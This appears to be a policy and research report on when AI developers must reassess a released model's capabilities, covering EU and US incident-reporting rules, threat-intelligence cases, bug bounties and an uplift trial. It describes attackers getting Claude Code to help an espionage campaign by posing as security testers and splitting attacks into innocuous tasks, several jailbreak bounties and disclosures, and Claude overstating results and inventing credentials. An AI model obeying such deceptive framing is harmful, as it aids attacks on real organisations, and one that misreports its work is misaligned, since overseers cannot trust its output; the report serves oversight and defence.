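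If the company finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", strengthen its safeguards and run another round of assessment. The Code does not require it to suspend sales while it is still assessing the risks. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point.

A flaw found in an older model can lead to the first full assessment of a newer one. The Code lets companies skip some duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". If new evidence shows that the reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

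An incident may also prompt signatories to review the framework itself. They do this every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review covers whether the procedures suit the risks expected over the next 12 months and whether staff have followed them. A company could complete it without testing the model involved in the incident.

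### A worked example of the deadlines

The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm and is counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only suspects that the model led to the harm, provided the link is reasonably likely.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
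| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose that attackers use a released model to break into a software company's network in February 2027. On Monday 1 March the developer matches the attack to accounts in its own logs. It resolves the incident on 10 May. If it uses all the time available at each stage, the schedule looks like this:

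| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Saturday 6 March | Initial report |
| Saturday 3 April | First intermediate report, four weeks later |
| Saturday 1 May | Second intermediate report |
| Monday 10 May | The developer resolves the incident |
| Friday 9 July | Final report, 60 days after resolution |
| No fixed date | Updated Model Report and the risk assessment behind it |

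The date of the break-in does not affect the schedule. The Code sets these periods in days but uses business days elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. If the attack had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, the first report would have been due on Wednesday 3 March. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow, and must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. This analysis is probably the most useful part for a reassessment, because it may show whether the attackers only got past a refusal or got the model to do something the testers had thought it couldn't.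 The final report must also cover any related patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

The updated Model Report is due only within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds for it. Once the company has approved the update internally, it must give the AI Office access within five business days, or in some cases up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. But the company controls when it approves the update. In the example, it could file every incident report on time and still be testing the model's capabilities on 9 July. The rule is much stricter for deliberate changes, because the company must finish the assessment before it releases an upgrade that requires an updated report.

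Leaving the date open makes sense because the Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations, and a five-day deadline would produce bad tests. The same figure is a rough guide to what is reasonable. Twenty business days from 1 March ends on 29 March, ignoring holidays, so a company that had not begun testing by June would need a good explanation.

Two other rules put some pressure on a slow company. It must report to the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which means it has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Companies must also provide an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. The Code allows exceptions to this regular update, much like those in OpenAI's framework, but a company must still update its report after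 an incident has undermined it.

### Who has signed, and what binds the others

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Few of the 21 make models advanced enough for that chapter to apply. Meta is not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it had declined to sign.

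A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must show by other means that it does. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which the assessment must continue throughout a model's life, so a non-signatory can't rely on its release tests alone. But it has not accepted the Code's five grounds for an update or its deadlines in days, and the Act requires it to report incidents "without undue delay".

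The Act's definition of a serious incident may also leave a gap for cyberattacks. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not name cybersecurity breaches, which the Code lists separately. A non-signatory whose model weights were stolen could argue that it had nothing to report until one of the listed harms followed. A signatory might make the same argument, since the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, but it would have to explain why the Code's five-day deadline for such breaches did not apply.

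In November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports, which covers the same information that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template is meant to help providers show that they comply with the Act itself, so it should also be useful to those that haven't signed the Code.

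The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations under the Act.

### What the Commission can do itself

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date, it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

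The most important of these powers for reassessment is testing a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the information it has is insufficient. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. The AI Office can therefore get a second opinion on a capability finding even if the developer sees no reason to reopen it.

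A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a test. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. An implementing regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025) requires the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, so one member with a worrying result cannot issue an alert alone. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the European Commission if they believe that its provider has broken the rules.

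Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where necessary and appropriate. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. A commitment to rerun certain tests by a certain date would supply the deadline that the Code lacks. All of these powers are discretionary, and an alert from the panel does not oblige the AI Office to test anything.

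### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

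California's definition is narrower than the Code's. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one of several specified ways. The fourth category, which requires no injury, applies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at the software company would probably not qualify unless it did damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk, so the developer might not have to report it to California, though it would have to report it to the AI Office within five days.

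SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, how it responds to critical safety incidents and what would lead it to update the framework. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. None of these provisions requires a developer to retest an unchanged model after an incident. The law doesn't require an independent audit either, although developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

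California law can indirectly require a reassessment. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise in that framework to reassess a model after certain evidence appears becomes a legal duty, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The choice between "will" and "may" therefore has legal consequences, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer "may".

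New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the time for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it probably also lets developers decide in their own frameworks whether to reassess a model. What the framework requires also matters under Illinois' SB 315 and any law that relies on outside auditors. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework can fault it for a missing capability assessment only if the framework or the law required one.

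## Reading reports of malicious use as evidence about capability

Much of the evidence that could prompt a reassessment comes from the developers' own investigators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all look for malicious users on their services, close those users' accounts and publish some of the cases as threat-intelligence reports. These cases can be valuable evidence about a released model because attackers have real targets and good reason to get as much out of the model as they can. But investigators write the reports mainly to help others defend themselves, so readers checking whether a capability finding still holds have to search them for the relevant facts.

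### How investigators build a case

An investigation usually begins with automated monitoring or a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led to the discovery of one of them, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic can also catch an operation while its organisers are still planning it, because people who use a model to choose targets and write material reveal both before they act.

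Investigators then work out which accounts and websites belong together. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single account, partly because their owner had hosted them on shared infrastructure. It attributed the operation to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had paid for it.

Attributions vary in strength, and outsiders often can't check them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI, without offering hard evidence, blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for part of a campaign to copy its reasoning models. A wrong attribution can distort a judgement about the model's capability, because an attacker's identity is often the best clue to how skilled the attacker was without the model.

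Once investigators have identified the accounts, the provider bans them, informs victims and authorities where appropriate, and improves its monitoring. Google also used what it learned from its September 2026 cases in its models' safety systems, according to SecurityBrief US. Publication may come much later. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its report on 13 November. A reviewer measuring how quickly a developer responded should count from the day of detection, because the developer had the evidence from that day.

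Google can sometimes see what happened on the victim's network as well as what the attacker asked a model to do, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's work, Gemini and the group's own research.

### What to extract from a report

Five facts matter for a reassessment, and few reports give all of them.

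| Fact | What to look for | Use in a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | A result that somebody confirmed, and the model that produced it | Comparison with the tests behind the capability finding |
| Model's share of the work | The steps the model carried out, and the steps that needed a person's decision or correction | Shows how much the model can do alone |
| Actor's own skill | Experience, staff, money and tools before the model came in | Shows who could repeat the result |
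| Failed attempts | Whether the model refused, tried and failed, or lost access when the provider stepped in | Separates weak capability from working safeguards |
| The alternative | What the same actor could have done with other tools or other models | Gives the uplift |

The attacker's set-up is another elicitation method, so if it produced a confirmed result that the developer's testers never obtained, the testers underestimated the model's capability. To make this comparison, the assessor has to know which model the attacker used, because a capability finding applies to a particular model.

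Failures are harder to interpret. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces, and the user switched to anonymous sources. The refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have written the accusation. If a model cooperates and still fails, that is better evidence of a limit on its capability, although a better set-up might overcome that limit.

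Sometimes the provider stops an attempt before it shows whether the model could do the task. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a China-linked group that used Gemini to design a framework for automated intrusions and tried to build it, but got no further. Google disabled the group's assets, which leaves open whether Gemini could have finished the framework.

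Only the alternative gives uplift, which can be written as a difference:

uplift = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success with the best alternative).

Suppose a group uses a model to attack 30 companies and breaks into five. If its members are experienced and would have broken into four with their usual tools, the model added one victim. If they are beginners who would have broken into none, it added five. The provider's logs might look much the same in both cases, because they record only the attack that took place.

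Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Separating the three is useful because a model can increase one a lot and another only a little. A group that makes its usual attack on ten times as many victims has gained scale without learning anything new. That gain could still matter for OpenAI's High threshold, which does not require a new route to severe harm.

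### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is probably the best-known report of this kind. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had built an automated framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, so counting all 30 targets as victims would greatly overstate what the model achieved.

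The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. Two examples in the report roughly show how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between 86% and 99% of the time spent in these examples.

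Clock time is a poor measure, though, because a model may spend an hour on something that an expert would do in ten minutes, or the reverse. Anthropic also would not have seen the hours people spent building the framework unless they used Claude for this, so the human share was probably larger than the logs show.

People also made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. The case shows that Claude could work for long stretches between these approvals, but nobody tried running the campaign without them, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded.

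Claude often overstated its findings during the operation and sometimes made up data, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Because of these errors, a log entry in which Claude reports breaking into a system is weak evidence for an assessor until someone has confirmed the break-in with the victim.

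The evidence for uplift is weaker than the evidence for autonomy. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and wrote that the framework gave it a scale typical of campaigns by nation states. A state-sponsored group would be expected to reach roughly that scale without AI. The model may have saved a great deal of labour, but Anthropic did not estimate what the group would have achieved without it. Anthropic also argued that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. That may be true, but this campaign cannot show it, because professionals ran it.

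Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The objection is fair, because Anthropic also named no victims and outsiders had to take the whole account on trust. But indicators would have helped confirm only that the attack took place. To check the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need the logs, or at least a sample of them with an explanation of how Anthropic counted.

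Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several other groups. It also states that the way GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of actor that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is still Anthropic's own account, but some outside evidence is consistent with it. Help Net Security describes a case Mandiant worked on in the second quarter of 2026, in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. Mandiant was investigating a break-in at an organisation, so it did not depend on an AI provider's logs.

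### Whether the case changed a capability finding

In response to GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, expanded its detection and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It also wrote that the case had informed its policies on cyber harm. These measures all concern safeguards, and Anthropic did not report any new test of the model or any change to a capability finding.

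A reason for this is that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, so there was no finding for the case to overturn. The policy listed cyberattacks as a field that needed more investigation. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic also wrote that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It therefore presented the campaign partly as confirmation of a known trend, but added that the speed of the change at scale had stood out.

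The emphasis on safeguards was reasonable, because the clearest evidence in the case is about how the operators deceived the model. But an assessor should also have asked whether Anthropic's testers had tried anything as good as the attackers' framework, which ran many copies of the model in parallel and kept their notes between sessions. If they hadn't, the company had learned of a stronger form of elicitation and should have added it to its tests. The published report doesn't show whether the testers had done this. It refers only to "Claude" and "Claude Code", without giving the model version, so outsiders can't match the attack to a set of test results.

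### The newest cases from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 shows how much the harm an operation does can differ from the uplift a model gives it. The report describes a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", that tried to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators ran a front research organisation whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI had never before reported disrupting one that spread so far.

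In the part of the campaign that spread furthest, the operators posed as a regional education authority and got some schools in Peru to organise activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

ChatGPT had little to do with this success. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and that fake material was a minority of the work. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's finding that AI had made the Russian operation and an Iranian one more efficient and their language more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those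 from before generative AI. The uplift was therefore modest, even though the reach was the widest OpenAI had recorded.

The operators also boasted a lot in the logs, whereas in the GTG-1002 case it was the model that exaggerated. CNA reports that the operators asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved, and that OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims.

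Influence operations fall outside the three fields in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so even a much larger effect would not have reopened a capability finding under it. Many other published cases also fall outside those fields. The seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are two scams, four covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting".

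Google's newest case is closer to a capability threshold. In September 2026 its analysts wrote that they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to the Hong Kong newspaper am730, it described the first case in which an AI agent developed a working attack with no human involvement. The framework, "exploit_agent", compares software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, and builds an attack on systems that have not installed the update. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that investigators linked the framework to activity against French websites.

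The November case does not fully reverse the September statement, because developing one attack without human help is a narrower task than running a whole campaign that way. But it shows how quickly "not yet observed" can go out of date, and a developer should not treat such a phrase as evidence that models lack an ability.

The task in this case was also limited, because the framework worked on flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at much greater scale. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. The Google case is therefore stronger evidence of faster attacks than of a new kind of attack. It is not necessarily evidence about Gemini, because Google's report also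 covers misuse of other companies' tools.

Cases that involve unknown flaws deserve more attention from reviewers of a cyber finding. In May 2026, Google announced the first exploit for an unknown flaw that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that ran Claude around the clock to look for such flaws. In one month, one of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment. In its own laboratory, the group also confirmed several flaws in a security product.

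Two of the group's members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group had more experience than novices but was not a typical state espionage team. Anthropic reported that it had banned the accounts and added monitoring. This case is a stronger reason than GTG-1002 to recheck a capability finding, because the model seems to have contributed to the discoveries themselves. An assessor with access to the logs could check how many of the dozen discoveries were real and how much guidance the students gave.

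### What providers cannot see

A provider can study an attacker's use of its own models much more easily than the rest of an operation. Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public sources and data from other companies. It also acknowledged seeing only Claude's part in GTG-1002, but suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers use other frontier models. That is plausible, but no one can confirm it from one service's logs.

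Attackers often combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that threat actors may switch models at different points in an operation. Each provider may then see requests that look harmless and conclude that its model contributed little, even though the models together did most of the operation's work. A provider can also make the opposite mistake and credit its own model with a result that depended on another model.

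Attackers who use stolen access keys can look like ordinary customers. One activist described in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only keys stolen from paying customers, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no record of how their models are used. The Israeli news site ynet reported in September 2026 that a Chinese espionage group had installed open models on its victims' cloud systems. The group got free computing power and avoided the monitoring that commercial services apply. These developers depend on victims, incident responders and researchers to discover misuse, and they can infer very little from a lack of reports.

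Monitoring also catches careless attackers more easily than careful ones. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. A group that wrote its own reports and used ChatGPT only occasionally would have been harder to find. The published cases may therefore leave out the most skilled users, who are the most likely to show what a model can do at its best.

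The provider then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical ones, so readers can't use them to calculate how often misuse happens or what share of attempts succeed. Commercial interests may also influence the choice. A dramatic case can make the model look powerful and the security team look alert, while a company has less reason to publish a case it missed for months. Anthropic and Google both sell AI for defence and recommend it in their reports.

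Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the period, and noted that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful tasks. This may be because the safeguards work, because few attackers had access, or because Anthropic missed some malicious activity, so it is not evidence that the models lack the capability.

### Sharing cases through the Frontier Model Forum

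Developers can fill some of these gaps by telling each other what they find. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as a way around a model's safeguards), threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

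Sharing information between developers is useful when an attack is spread over several services. If one company sees a group planning an intrusion and another sees the same group writing the code, together they may be able to work out what the models contributed. Developers can also warn each other long before a public report comes out. That matters to signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, who may have to reassess their own models after another developer's near miss.

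Whether the warning can help with a reassessment depends on what the company shares. A list of network addresses lets the recipient find the same attackers on its own service, but it isn't evidence of what a model can do. To check a capability finding, the recipient needs to know the task, the model, the tools the model could use and the result that investigators confirmed. It could then test its own model with a similar set-up in a closed environment. Companies may hesitate to give competitors that much detail, and a description precise enough to reproduce an attack is dangerous if it leaks.

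The channel also has limited reach, because a developer outside the Forum may never receive the warning. Outsiders can't easily tell what members exchange. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 mentions notifying "industry partners" but doesn't name them. To find out whether the arrangement works, an auditor would have to ask a member for its record of warnings received and check whether any reached the people responsible for capability findings.

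## Taking in findings from researchers, bug bounties and government testers

The Frontier Model Forum passes warnings between its member companies. Users, academics, bug bounty hunters and government testers report to developers through other channels. Their findings range from a single odd chat response to the results of weeks of testing with a model's safeguards switched off.

| Source | What it can show | How it reaches the developer | What it usually changes |
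|---|---|---|---|
| Users and independent researchers | A safeguard failing in the product as sold | A reporting form, an email or a public post | The safeguard that failed |
| Bug bounties | Whether a determined person can defeat a particular safeguard | A private submission under the programme's rules | The safeguard, and the tests for later models |
| Academic papers | What a model can do with a better method, or how much it helps people | Publication, often months after the work | Methods for testing later models |
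| Government testers | Abilities with the safeguards off, and the strength of the safeguards | A confidential report, sometimes followed by publication | Safeguards, and the developer's account of the model's risks |

### Disclosures by users and independent researchers

If an ordinary customer gets a dangerous answer with all the product's safeguards on, a safeguard has failed under real conditions. A screenshot seldom shows more than that. To compare the answer with a capability finding, staff need the model's version, its settings and tools, the number of attempts and the full output, and a qualified person must check that the answer is correct.

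Security researchers report software flaws through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, describes how this routine developed over three decades, guided largely by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The routine only partly fits AI. MITRE, which maintains the main public catalogue of software flaws, recognises some flaws in machine-learning systems, but many kinds have no precedent in the catalogue.

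The routine also gets harder when a flaw affects several companies. A prompt that defeats one company's refusals may well work on its rivals' models, so a researcher who tells only that company before publishing exposes the others. *FLARE-AI* points to Vultron, a formal protocol for coordinating disclosures among several vendors, as one option.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needed its own version of the routine. They proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for the researchers who file reports. They also wanted developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and they called for a shared system to pass each report to every company it concerns. A standard form would be particularly useful for reassessment if it had separate fields for what the model achieved and how the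 researcher got past the safeguard.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith. Researchers need one because, in a provider's logs, someone checking whether a model will help with a weapon looks much like someone who wants the weapon, so the provider may close the account halfway through the work. A safe harbour that covers only conventional security bugs would not help a biologist who studies a model's answers about pathogens. The protections in the EU Code appear to cover only evaluators the company has selected.

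### How Anthropic checked the report about Fable 5

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, and the US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had to infer that the concern was a jailbreak. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

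Anthropic then ran something close to a small capability check by giving the same tasks to weaker models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration attack in the report. If a small, older model can do a task, Fable's success at it doesn't indicate a new ability.

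This check takes little work, and any developer could run it within days of receiving a jailbreak report. However, it shows only that the tasks in the report were easy, and the Amazon researchers may not have tried hard ones. To find out what else an attacker could get, testers would have to use the same bypass on tasks that weaker models fail. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak did not unlock the stronger cyber abilities of its restricted model, Mythos 5. That is the right claim to test, but Anthropic's statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

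Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a classifier, a separate program that checks requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The Decoder notes that it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

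### What bug bounties test

In its recent bug bounties, OpenAI has mostly looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in July, set ten levels of questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September and required one prompt that would get all ten questions answered from a clean chat.

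The next programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was narrower. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application, and used five questions. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that didn't trigger moderation, and took applications from 23 April to 22 June. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000, including for GPT-5.5. A permanent programme suits released models better than a two-month one because people keep discovering new techniques after the deadline.

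OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any of these bounties, so we can't tell how many people tried or how many won. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a safeguard works if 500 skilled people spent a month trying to break it, but very weak evidence if ten people spent an afternoon.

Anthropic disclosed more about a contest in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a prototype classifier meant to stop a model from answering questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A small team testing for a few days might easily have found nothing and judged the classifier secure.

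Anthropic's newest programme covers jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is and what response it should trigger. This standard could supply the written triggers that most company frameworks lack. But if it rates only how widely a jailbreak works, it will miss the rare case in which a narrow jailbreak produces alarming output.

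A bounty submission normally provides no new evidence of capability. The organisers choose the questions and need to know the right answers to judge the entries, so they usually already know that the model can answer them. The exception is an answer better than any the developer's own tests produced. Staff can check for this by putting the same question to the version of the model that almost never refuses. If that version answers equally well, the submission only calls the safeguard into question. If it does worse, the hunter has found a better way to elicit the capability as well as a jailbreak, and the people responsible for the capability finding should see the submission.

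A good submission is still useful after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and reruns them against new models, including Astra, to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

### Papers that get more out of a model

Academic researchers have less access than government testers, but they publish their methods, so a developer can repeat the work. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei and colleagues examined how much an attacker with a small budget could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They used InterCode CTF, a set of practice challenges in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, they raised the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting point. A gain of that size would take an agent from solving 50 challenges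 in a hundred to solving more than 70.

The agent was much weaker than today's models, and practice challenges are far easier than real networks, but the method still applies. A hacking agent can often check whether an attempt worked, so its owner can use a few hours of computing to try variations and keep the ones that succeed.

Some models benefit more than others from extra resources. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were among the models that scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark of machine-learning work, with larger computing and data budgets. A developer would have to rerun its own tests to learn how much its model gains.

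Developers also have reason to be selective about outside results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user asking a question would. A low score on such a test reveals little about an agent that can use tools for hours. But a dangerous result is more worrying when a crude method was enough to produce it, provided the result is real.

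### The biology trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied how much models help ordinary people rather than skilled testers. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

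Four of the 77 people who had models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). By the earlier formula, the measured uplift was about −1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

Despite this result, the models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but both groups did far worse. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

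Other measures favoured the models slightly. In growing cells, the simplest of the central tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*P* = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also completed more of the steps in each task on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an after-the-fact analysis and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That looks like a modest benefit to me, but the evidence is not firm.

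The transcripts suggest why the models did not help more. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong materials for the harder task of assembling DNA. Novices could not always spot the errors. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone better at prompting, or using a model connected to better software, might have succeeded where these participants failed, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk.

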